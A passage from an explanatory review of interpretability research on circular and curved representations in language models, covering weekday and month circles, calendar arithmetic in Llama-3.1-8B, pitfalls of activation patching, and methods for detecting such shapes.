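Llama does use circles for this addition, but with the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found sums on circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. When they moved the activation along these circles, Llama's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours also changed. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the answer.

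In layer 18's MLP, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent, mostly through errors on pairs of large numbers. The neurons that mattered for calendar questions were all among these 28, except for one in the hours task.

Each neuron in Llama's MLP computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one sum through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. This provides the multiplication needed to add angles. For calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the starting value and another that depends on the offset. In one of these neurons, the first factor responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

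The neurons fall into groups that share a period, and each group writes to the plane for that period. For four hours after 18:00, the period-10 neurons together produce a vector at the angle for 2, the last digit of 22. The two neurons with period 2 distinguish even sums from odd ones. Removing only those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

These results cover one model and questions that require counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "four months before July", and they don't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

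### Seven states or a continuous ring?

Researchers also disagree about whether the days form a continuous ring or only seven separate states. Engels and colleagues inferred a continuous ring from the shifts for "very early" and "very late" in a plot of activations at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, and did not test this with an intervention. Gupta and colleagues used clock times, interventions and natural text to argue for seven states in Llama-3.1-8B.

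If the circle were a weekly clock, each day would cover one seventh of it, so the earliest and latest times would lie up to about 26 degrees from the day's centre. Gupta and colleagues measured far less, 6.3 degrees. Clock time produced large changes in the activations, but 99.8 per cent of that variation lay outside the weekday plane.

Interventions supported the same conclusion. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle, based on the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore represents the time of day elsewhere.

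In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", less certain wording moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius, so uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because neighbouring days are too close to separate cleanly.

In excerpts from web pages, activations for a single weekday were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. The researchers then put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and found that the preceding text shifted all seven together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters.

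Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly. They repeated the layer-2 measurements in two other models, using small movements along the circle. Later activations were 3.7 times as sensitive to movement between days as to movement at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL.

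They interpret the steps as a sign of seven discrete states, because earlier work found that activations from normal text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. They acknowledge that the cause of these stable regions is unclear and that low sensitivity may not identify them reliably. The scores for weekday names also account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are discrete words, so they may be more likely to show separate states than a continuous concept such as colour.

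### Which findings conflict?

Most of the results fit together once they are placed by token and layer. The table follows a calendar question through Llama-3.1-8B.

| Place in the model | What the experiments show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday or month token, early layers | Position on the circle identifies the starting value. Points between days have a step-like effect. | Engels and colleagues in related models, Gupta and colleagues |
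| Final token, around layer 18 | The model adds two numbers using circles with decimal periods. | Feucht and colleagues |
| Final token, from layers 22 to 25 | The answer lies on a weekday or month circle. | Feucht and colleagues |
| Final token, layer 28 | Moving along the answer's curve changes the output smoothly. | Wurgaft and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues |

Gupta and colleagues' steering results on arithmetic questions support this sequence. Moving the weekday token's activation produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. At the answer position, steering failed before layer 18 and then improved, with a success rate of 83 per cent at layer 31.

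The smooth steering at layer 28 is also compatible with seven discrete states. Only a few layers remain between that activation and the output scores, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives both days similar scores, and the probabilities change gradually as the point moves, even if the halfway point means nothing to the model. At layer 2, the remaining layers can move the point towards one day or the other.

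Later evidence conflicts with two claims. The first is that the model does its arithmetic in the weekday and month circles. In Llama-3.1-8B, these circles hold the starting value and later the answer, but the model does the addition in another form. Nobody has run the tests between tasks on Mistral 7B, so that model might work differently. The second claim is that the weekday circle represents continuous time, which Gupta and colleagues' clock-time experiments contradict.

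Knowing whether the circle has seven states or a continuum gives little evidence about whether the model rotates. Turning a heptagon by a seventh of a full turn moves each corner to the next, so a network could rotate through whole days without using any point in between. The evidence against rotation by days comes from the base-10 results.

A model may also use only part of a shape for a given operation. Hindupur and colleagues call this view "clay-like", in contrast to the "crystal-like" view that a model uses a curve as a whole. Their example is a small network trained to track the largest number so far. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction the network used to compare them. A direction that predicts a value well may therefore have little to do with a given operation on that value.

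### When patching creates the effect it measures

Most of these conclusions depend on changing a small part of an activation, which can give misleading results. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. The first, a, is 1 for Monday and −1 for Tuesday, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use b, but it is 0 in every prompt about days, so the model must get the day from somewhere else. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches the activation for Monday, (1, 0), into a run about Tuesday, whose activation was originally (−1, 0).

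| Direction patched | Activation afterwards | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | No |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | No |
| Halfway between a and b | (0, 1) | Yes |

Patching the diagonal direction changes the output by converting a difference that the model ignores into a value of b that never occurs in these prompts. The direction still seems to encode the day, because it differs between the prompts and patching it changes the output. A search that optimises for an effect on the output can select such a direction.

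Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this problem an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, whose group had developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in a reply the following year. They argued that the definition also covers explanations that researchers would regard as sound, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their patches. Both sides' arguments make it important to look for evidence beyond a successful patch.

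Feucht and colleagues used this kind of search, so the objection applies to their first step. The transfer between tasks is much harder to explain as an accident. The researchers ran the searches for addition and for months separately, and we would not expect an accidental direction to turn 6 + 8 into February or to keep 9 apart from 21. Removing the 28 neurons also damaged ordinary runs with no patch from another prompt. The researchers had used the search to choose those neurons, but the layer still worked fairly well when only they remained.

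This problem affects the results of Engels and colleagues less, because they trained their probe to read the day, not to change the answer. The SAE plane, also found without access to the answers, gave similar results. However, their interventions replaced the rest of the activation with an average, which moves the model away from its normal states.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting a curve to natural activations helps exclude spurious solutions. The curve passes through averages of real activations, but a smooth formula determines the points between them. Gupta and colleagues found almost no natural activations between the averages on the weekday circle, so even steering along a fitted curve can put the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce.

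## Which methods can recover a circle, and what must they be told first?

A circular probe can find a circle's plane only if the researcher already suspects that the circle exists. Some other methods need labelled values but no guess about the shape, and others work on unlabelled activations. Methods that assume less can find more kinds of structure, but it is harder to work out what their results represent.

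### Testing a list of shapes

A circular probe measures how well a circle fits, but not whether a line or a set of clusters would fit better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare the candidates directly. Their method takes activations with known values, such as dates, and a formula for how far apart any two values should be. For a circle of radius 1, with dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle:

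```
d(y₁, y₂) = 2 sin( π · min(|y₁ − y₂|, 1 − |y₁ − y₂|) )
```

The method then fits a linear map from the activations to three dimensions, so that distances after mapping match those given by the formula as closely as possible. The researcher repeats this with formulas for lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes, and chooses between them by comparing their stress on unseen activations. Stress is the sum of the squared errors in distance divided by the sum of the squared target distances.

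Tiblias and colleagues gave models short passages about three people, each with a date, a time or a duration, followed by a question. When they asked who came first, a circle fitted the dates best in most models. When they asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters at the last token of the prompt. The best-fitting shape therefore depends on the question as well as the concept.

Shuffled labels gave much worse scores, so the method doesn't simply fit whatever shape it is given. But the scores for different shapes are often close. For the locations of cities in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, and three alternatives scored between 1.93 and 2.12. The researchers had to repeat the fits many times to establish which shape scored highest, and that shape is only the best of the ones they tested.

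They then added random noise to the date token's activation in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise within the fitted subspace reduced accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Accuracy evidently depends on the information in the fitted subspace, but noise would do similar damage whatever shape the representation had there.

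### Learning the shape from labelled values

Modell's Manifold Probe needs activations with numerical labels but no list of shapes. An ordinary linear probe learns a direction for a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe adjusts the target as well. For activations x with values z, its first stage finds a function f, a direction w and an offset b that minimise

```
average of ( f(z) − w·x − b )²
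```

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. Penalties on large weights and on sharply curving functions limit overfitting. The probe then finds a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

The second stage finds the direction u that carries each function, by using the function to predict the activations. This direction can differ from w, because w also has to avoid interference from other features. Together, the functions and their directions give the estimated curve, u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

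We can work out what the probe would return for a true circle. Suppose that x = c + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) plus noise, where θ = 2πz/p and the noise averages zero and is unrelated to z. For any direction w, the average of w·x at a given value of z is

```
w·c + r (w·u) cos θ + r (w·v) sin θ
```

The best function for that w is this average, shifted and rescaled to meet the two conditions. It is always a mixture of cos θ and sin θ, so it is a single wave, √2 cos(θ − α). The next function must be uncorrelated with this one, which leaves √2 sin(θ − α). The activations contain no other information about z, so a third function would have an R² of about zero. The probe therefore finds a cosine and a sine without being told to look for them. If the noise is equal in all directions, α is arbitrary, but it affects only the axes of the plot.

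The curvature penalty favours slow waves. It uses the squared second derivative, which grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so a wave of frequency 3 is penalised 81 times as much as a wave of frequency 1. The method could therefore miss a weak, fast circle. But the penalty should separate two circles with equal radii and different frequencies, which PCA would mix.

The probe would reveal little about weekdays, for the same reason a circular probe can fit them in any order. It would find six functions it could predict almost perfectly, and combining them would only recover the average activation for each of the seven days.

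Modell tried the probe on Llama 2-7b with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and of 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, the first function of the release date was almost the date itself, and an ordinary linear probe predicted the date about as well. The activations also encoded several curved functions of the date. Modell rotated the leading five functions so that each was close to zero for most of the period. The rotated functions picked out separate decades, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on unseen works. For places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and a similar rotation of 32 functions isolated many individual states.

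To test whether the model uses the date curve, Modell added the curve's vector for a target year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of a work's title. Modell then measured the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. Across 1,400 works, this probability peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and was back to normal by layer 20. The steering only partly worked, but it shows that the curve influences the model's answers.

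Neither dates across seven decades nor places in one country form a cycle, so the probe's performance on a real circle is unknown. The probe may also need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. Modell suggests reducing the activations with PCA when fewer examples are available, but that could discard a small circle.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Without labels, a method has to establish from the activations alone which directions belong together. SAEs tile a circle because each atom is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a small subspace, or block, as the unit instead. They start from a model that Bhalla and colleagues call an additive mixture of manifolds, in which each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. Only a few shapes should be present at once, but the position on each shape can vary freely.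 The penalty therefore counts blocks rather than coordinates:

```
loss = |x − (z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …)|² + λ · (number of blocks in use)
```

Each block D contains several directions, and each z is a list of coordinates along them, which can be negative. The encoder selects blocks by the length of z. That length is constant around a circle centred on the origin, so one two-dimensional block can represent every point. For the circle of radius 1 in the earlier SAE example, with λ = 0.1, such a block has a loss of 0.100. The best SAE code in that example, a ring of 32 atoms, had a loss of 0.103, so tiling no longer gives the lowest loss.

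Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method on artificial activations made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres, tori and other shapes. For each shape, they measured how much of its variance the best-matching block reproduced. The average R² was 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The comparison favours blocks because a single SAE direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle, and the data match the method's assumptions.

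The same test shows that it matters how a method combines subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues measured an R² of 0.38 for this model, which represents an activation as a weighted average of the regions' contributions, whereas the artificial activations were sums. When they added the contributions instead, R² rose to 0.88.

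Fel and colleagues tested a trained network, the older image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers already knew that some of its neurons detect curves at particular orientations. It takes many of these neurons, or many SAE atoms, to cover the full 360 degrees, but a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As they turned an artificial curve, the block's output traced a closed loop. Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of its variance. The frequency-2 component repeats every 180 degrees, which could explain why some of the neurons' responses do too.

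They did not intervene on this loop, but they did steer SDXL, an image generator. Moving within a block changed the appearance of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee, though those blocks contained more complicated shapes than a circle. They also suspect that block sparsity doesn't suit language directly, so its success with images may not carry over.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change what each dictionary element measures. An SAE atom responds to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The elements of a bilinear autoencoder respond to weighted sums of squares, such as

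```
(u·x)² + (v·x)²
```

If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle of radius r centred on the origin, the sum of the squared dot products with u and v equals r² at every point on the circle. The sum stays the same if u and v rotate within the plane, so any such pair works equally well. One element can detect the whole circle, and the two dot products give the position on it.

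The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of coordinates in x, with a penalty favouring elements that respond selectively. An activation and its negative have the same products, so the reconstruction loses the overall sign.

Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Elements that could combine several directions gave better reconstructions than elements limited to one. At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the combined elements. One responded to years, and another placed uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues describe cones, clusters and gradual transitions between concepts, rather than circles. They leave interventions to future work.

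The individual elements were also unstable. Autoencoders with similar sparsity settings agreed by more than 90 per cent on the overall subspace, but across settings their individual elements agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent. Agreement on the subspace is not enough to find a circle, because a researcher needs the right two directions in one element.

### Splitting the space into independent parts

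In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for a rotation of the whole activation space that puts unrelated information into separate groups of coordinates. To find it, they project many activations onto the subspace of each group and minimise the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour.

To see why this can work, suppose 10,000 activations have independent random positions on two circles of radius 1. In the plane of either circle, the points lie along a curve, and the nearest neighbour is about 0.0003 away on average. In a plane that combines one axis from each circle, the points fill a square, and the average distance is about 0.009, roughly 30 times as far. The method can therefore separate equal circles that PCA would mix. The distances differ less if both circles represent the same quantity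 at different frequencies, because the points in the mixed plane then still lie along a curve.

Huang and Hahn's method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any pair that shares too much information. In an artificial test, they compressed 40 features from two groups into 12 dimensions, and the method recovered each group's subspace almost perfectly.

For GPT-2 small, they chose five pieces of information that earlier studies had located, such as the identity of the previous token. They patched one subspace at a time and used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The average was 0.71 for their subspaces, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE atoms, 0.38 for the better of two PCA baselines and 0.21 for random subspaces. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found one subspace that mattered when the model recalled a fact from training and another when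 it copied a fact from the prompt.

In language models, the smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions. A weekday circle would fill only a small part of such a subspace, and the researcher would still have to find it. The method also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular, which may not hold if the model stores many features in superposition.

### Detecting a loop from distances

Persistent homology, a method from topology, detects loops without finding any directions. The usual construction, which *TIPS* (2026) applies to the tokens of a question inside a language model, links every pair of points within a distance ε of each other and fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked. As ε increases, the links may form a loop, and the triangles eventually cover the hole. *HOLE* (2025), which applies the method to neural networks more generally, follows the common practice of treating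 loops that persist over a wide range of ε as structure and short-lived ones as noise.

On the weekday heptagon, neighbouring days become linked when ε reaches 0.87 radii, which closes the loop. The triangles don't cover the hole until ε reaches 1.95 radii, when every day is linked to every other. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, all the distances would be equal, so every link and triangle would appear at once and no loop would form.

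Rotating the residual stream preserves all distances, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. The researcher doesn't need to know the calendar order either.

However, every active feature contributes to the distances between activations. For a circle of radius 1, suppose the other features add 20 to the squared distance between any two activations. The loop then forms at ε = 4.56 and disappears at 4.88. It lasts while ε grows by only 7 per cent, compared with 125 per cent without the other features, so small differences between contexts could hide it. If the other features include more circles, the activations lie on a torus with one dimension for each circle, and the number of points needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of circles.

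Neuroscientists have had more success with topological methods in animals. They found a ring in the activity of cells that track a mouse's head direction, and a torus in the activity of rats' grid cells, which track location. They could select cells that serve the same function and record them many times as the animal moved, whereas in a language model, thousands of features share the same residual stream.

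Averaging the activations for each day removes most of the interference, but it requires labels and leaves only seven points. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used 7 to 12 averages at a time and treated persistent homology only as a supporting check. When they gave models an invented cyclic order for meaningless tokens, the most persistent loop in two Gemma models was 8.4 and 11.5 times as persistent as in random points. When they described a tree instead, the ratio was 2.0 for the larger Gemma model but 4.7 for a Qwen model, so a fairly persistent loop can appear even when the structure is not a cycle.

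In their main experiment, they told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one. At the last token of the prompt, distances between Gemma-31B's average activations correlated at 0.87 with distances in the scrambled order and at −0.03 with those in the calendar order. A researcher who tested only the calendar order at that token would have missed the cycle. A smaller model, Qwen-9B, mostly kept the calendar order.

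David and Fomin also replaced one day's activation with another's. The two largest models then output the day that followed the replacement day in the scrambled order. This shows that the models used the order in the prompt, but not that they used the circle, because the swap replaced the whole activation at that token.

### Has any method found an unsuspected circle?

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | Known circles recovered | How it can fail |
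|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | The concept, its order and its period | A plane | Weekdays, months, digits | With few values, it can fit any order |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | Numerical labels and a list of shapes | The best shape on the list | Dates, in most models tested | The list may omit the right shape, and scores are often close |
| Manifold Probe | Numerical labels and smooth functions | Readable functions and their directions | In theory only | It needs many examples and adds little for seven values |
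| Clustering of SAE atoms | Similar atoms that tile the circle | Groups of atoms to plot | Weekdays and months | It misses circles that a few dissimilar atoms capture |
| Block-sparse dictionary | Sums of points in small subspaces | Blocks and positions within them | Artificial circles, curve orientation | It may not suit language |
| Bilinear autoencoder | A few active quadratic patterns | Small subspaces | In theory only | Individual elements vary between autoencoders |
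| Subspace splitting | Independent, perpendicular subspaces | A division of the whole space | In theory only | The subspaces are much larger than a plane |
| Persistent homology | Distances that mainly reflect one feature | Loops and their lifetimes | Cycles declared in a prompt | Noise, few points or other features can hide or mimic a loop |

None of these methods has yet found a circle that nobody suspected and that interventions later confirmed. Engels and colleagues came closest. They found the weekday and month circles without labels and then confirmed by intervention that models use them, but weekdays and months are among the first cycles anyone would think to check.

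Another candidate, the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, was less obvious and passed intervention tests, but it has two ends, so it isn't a circle. The orientation loop in InceptionV1 is closed, but it connects curve detectors that researchers already knew about, and nobody has tested it by intervention.

To confirm an unsuspected circle, a researcher would also have to work out what it represents, because testing it by intervention requires predicting the effect. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) describes a way to match each loop that persistent homology detects to one or more known cyclic variables. The researcher has to supply the list of variables, so the method can't identify a variable that isn't on it.

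## Is this a general obstacle to reverse-engineering trained networks?

Methods for finding circles have mostly confirmed ones that researchers already suspected, so it is hard to tell how much similar structure these methods miss. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the existing theory but allow features to have more than one dimension. Others would replace directions with curves and surfaces as the basic units of analysis. Still others would start from a network's neurons and focus less on the shapes that activations form.

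### Keeping the linear view

The smallest change is to keep the linear representation hypothesis but stop requiring every feature to be a single direction. Chris Olah made the case for this in the July 2024 notes from Anthropic. The weekday-circle paper, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, takes the same position. Its first version set off a debate about what "linear" meant, and Engels and colleagues later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. Their revised hypothesis writes an activation as

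```
x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …
```

Each f lists the coordinates of one feature, and each V maps those coordinates into activation space. An ordinary feature has one coordinate. The weekday circle has two, and the columns of its V are the vectors u and v. Only a few features are active on any given input, and the subspaces of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

The older hypothesis could already describe a circle by treating its cosine and sine as two features. Engels and colleagues' version is stricter because it requires features that are active together to vary independently, and a circle's cosine and sine don't vary independently.

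If this view is right, most existing tools need only small changes. A probe can predict two coordinates, a patch can replace an activation's component in a plane, and a block-sparse dictionary can replace an SAE.

Features in real text are unlikely to be independent, though. The month is related to the weather and the holidays, for example, so the equation is probably an approximation. A linear feature also doesn't have to be one that people can understand. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats linearity and interpretability as separate assumptions.

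### Explaining where the features lie

Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that a list of features would be incomplete even if an SAE worked perfectly. Someone given only a description of every feature and the inputs on which it fires could build a substitute activation space by assigning the features almost perpendicular directions. Sunday would then be no closer to Monday than Thursday is, so a model could do less with the substitute. Adding the SAE's decoder matrix would restore the original arrangement, but a huge table of numbers would not explain it.

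Mendel argues that if superposition fully explained the activations, only noise should remain once researchers have described every SAE atom. The circles are Mendel's clearest evidence that structure remains. Two-dimensional maps of the atoms also show rich patterns, and larger dictionaries split an atom into several related ones that lie close together.

Mendel also offers a reason why SAEs might work well without finding the units the model computes with. Suppose the distance between two points reflects how much the sentences they represent differ in meaning. Sentences about blue boats will then lie near those about other blue things and near those about other boats. A method that looks for clusters will find these groups, but they result from how the space represents meaning and need not be units the model computes with.

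Bhalla and colleagues propose that geometric objects should be the units of interpretability. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis, which focuses on directions, doesn't account for meaningful distances between points. When they moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B between the averages for different values of a concept, the model's predictions changed smoothly in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code. They don't claim that networks are sums of such objects, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly a hope.

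Bhalla and colleagues' formula is very close to that of Engels and colleagues. Both express an activation as a sum of a few objects, each in its own small subspace, and any of these objects can be a circle. The disagreement is mainly about when the analysis is complete. On the modest view, finding the plane is most of the work, whereas Bhalla and colleagues would also want to know the shape and how the model moves along it.

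### When the features don't add up

Both formulas assume that a model's features add up to its activations. This can fail even if every feature is a plain direction. Suppose that some circuits in a model read the two coordinates of the weekday circle, while others look up facts about particular days and so read the directions d₀ to d₆, which point from the centre to each day. For a point x on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, both of these equations hold:

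```
x = (x·u) u + (x·v) v
x = (2/7) · [ (x·d₀) d₀ + (x·d₁) d₁ + … + (x·d₆) d₆ ]
```

The day features and the coordinates u and v each account for the whole of x, so a dictionary that included both sets at full strength would count everything twice. Choosing one set makes circuits that use the other look complicated. For example, a circuit that reads u connects to all seven days in a diagram built from days, while a circuit about Wednesdays becomes a mixture of u and v in a diagram built from coordinates. The same difficulty would arise if a model stored hundreds of animals as combinations of attributes such as size and furriness.

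One could treat the coordinates as the real units and the days as combinations of them. This describes the activations adequately but the circuits less well, because a circuit that looks up facts about Wednesday uses one particular combination, and a diagram should show which one. A researcher could avoid choosing between coordinates and days by starting from the weights and recording which directions each circuit reads and writes.

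### Starting from the neurons

Another reason to begin with the mechanism is that a model may not use the structure we find in its activations. The work on word statistics showed that text alone can produce a circle of months, whether or not a model uses it. Mendel argues more generally, in a footnote, that training data contain far more structure than any current model uses, so a powerful enough tool can find structure that the model cannot use. Mendel proposes restricting the search to structure the model could compute with.

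MLP neurons are a natural place to start because the nonlinear function applied to each one makes their axes special. Researchers had largely given up on them because many respond to several unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) re-examined them in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

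Two other recent studies suggest the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when one counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how one distinguishes one function from two.

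If neurons are this readable, the outlook for reverse-engineering is better than the difficulty of finding circles suggests, but circles are still needed. In the modular addition network, a neuron with frequency 14 responds to numbers roughly 8 apart. That description is accurate, but one has to examine many neurons together to see that the algorithm adds angles. Similarly, the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to circles as groups. The two approaches can support each other, because studying neurons shows where a calculation happens and studying the geometry can show what a group of neurons computes.

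*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Zhao, 2026) provides evidence that the shape itself can matter. Zhao trained a 53-million-parameter language model on text with little arithmetic, and added a penalty that pulled each number's representation towards its own point on a helix. The penalty raised accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over training, from 18 to 70 per cent. The gain held in models of up to 1.07 billion parameters. A seven-billion-parameter model that was still learning addition reached 90 per cent accuracy about five times sooner with the helix than without it.

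A model given a helix learns to add faster, which makes it harder to dismiss the helix as a by-product. But a model without the penalty might still learn to add in another way. Zhao also trained models with six shapes for six concepts and saw gains on all of them. Those gains are weaker evidence about geometry, because the targets for five of the six encoded the answers.

### Too many explanations

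Starting from causal mechanisms also requires a way to tell which mechanism a network uses. The usual test starts with a proposed algorithm and one of its intermediate variables, such as the starting month. A researcher chooses a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activation into a list of numbers, and assigns some of those numbers to the variable. The researcher then replaces them with the corresponding numbers from another run, reverses the map and lets the network continue. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used on calendar questions, is a version of this test that allows only linear maps.

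Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm that solves a task then passes perfectly in any network that solves it. The most important conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output can be produced by some activation. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can work like a lookup table that assigns the activation the variable's value for that input. After the swap, the reverse map can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires.

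Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then reads an unfinished sentence in which Kristi gives it to someone, and has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random, untrained weights.

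Restricting the maps to linear ones makes it possible again to distinguish a trained network from a random one, and one layer from another. In the largest of these Pythia models, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third, whereas flexible maps did almost equally well in every layer.

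The drawback of this restriction is that it assumes the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that a researcher can learn a flexible map from limited data. One algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they attribute to the flexible map being too small.

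Llama's month arithmetic shows how a flexible map could mislead. When the model works out which month is six months after August, layer 18 holds the sum 8 + 6 = 14. A flexible map could split every such sum into the number of whole years and the remainder after dividing by 12. Swapping the remainders between two runs would then change the answer in the same way as moving a point around a month circle, so the layer would appear to hold a month rather than a sum.

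Linear maps alone don't remove this ambiguity. Patching the whole sum from one month question into another also produces the right month, so the result fits both accounts. Feucht and colleagues separated them by patching into ordinary addition problems, where the two accounts imply different results.

### Codes that are not linear

Sutter and colleagues list the weekday circles and the number helix among the evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. But a linear map is enough to isolate a circle, because it can put the circle's plane into two coordinates that a researcher swaps together. Researchers therefore don't need the flexible maps that make the test uninformative in order to study circles.

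Other kinds of codes might be a general obstacle to reverse-engineering. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest ones stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude instead of giving each position its own directions.

Decimal notation works in a similar way. The single number 0.472 can store the digits 4, 7 and 2, but one has to subtract 0.4 before reading the 7. All three digits share one direction, so a patch along it changes them together. A linear probe for the second digit fails for the same reason as a probe for the last digit of numbers on a line. Allowing features to have more dimensions doesn't help.

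The larger networks in the same study used linear representations, which suggests that limited space encouraged the magnitude code. A transformer probably needs this code less on this task because it keeps a separate vector for each token and can attend to earlier ones. Transformers might still use such codes for other information.

### How common are these shapes?

Bhalla and colleagues call curved shapes "ubiquitous" in language models. They tested this on concepts that vary continuously, such as age and temperature, using sentences they wrote so that little else changed. Curves are likely under those conditions because the principal components of any smooth sequence tend to bend. The results support the claim for continuous concepts, but provide little evidence about concepts such as sarcasm or legal language.

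Engels and colleagues searched less selectively and found much less. Circles made up about 0.6 per cent of the SAE clusters they inspected in GPT-2 and 0.1 per cent in Mistral 7B. Those rates are probably too low, because the search misses any circle that the SAE captures with a few dissimilar atoms.

Mendel suspects that circular representations are typical and that researchers have looked mainly where they were easy to find. A circle is easy to see in a two-dimensional plot, and the work on modular addition had prepared people to look for one. This possible bias is a good reason to distrust low counts of circular representations, but it doesn't establish a higher count.

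The answer also depends on whether one counts features or how much text they affect. GPT-2's position helix is a single feature, but it is present at every token. The weekday circle is also a single feature, but it is relevant only to a small part of text, where it can be substantial. Its plane held 25 per cent of the variance in Gupta and colleagues' weekday activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting curve is similarly specialised and matters mainly for line breaks.

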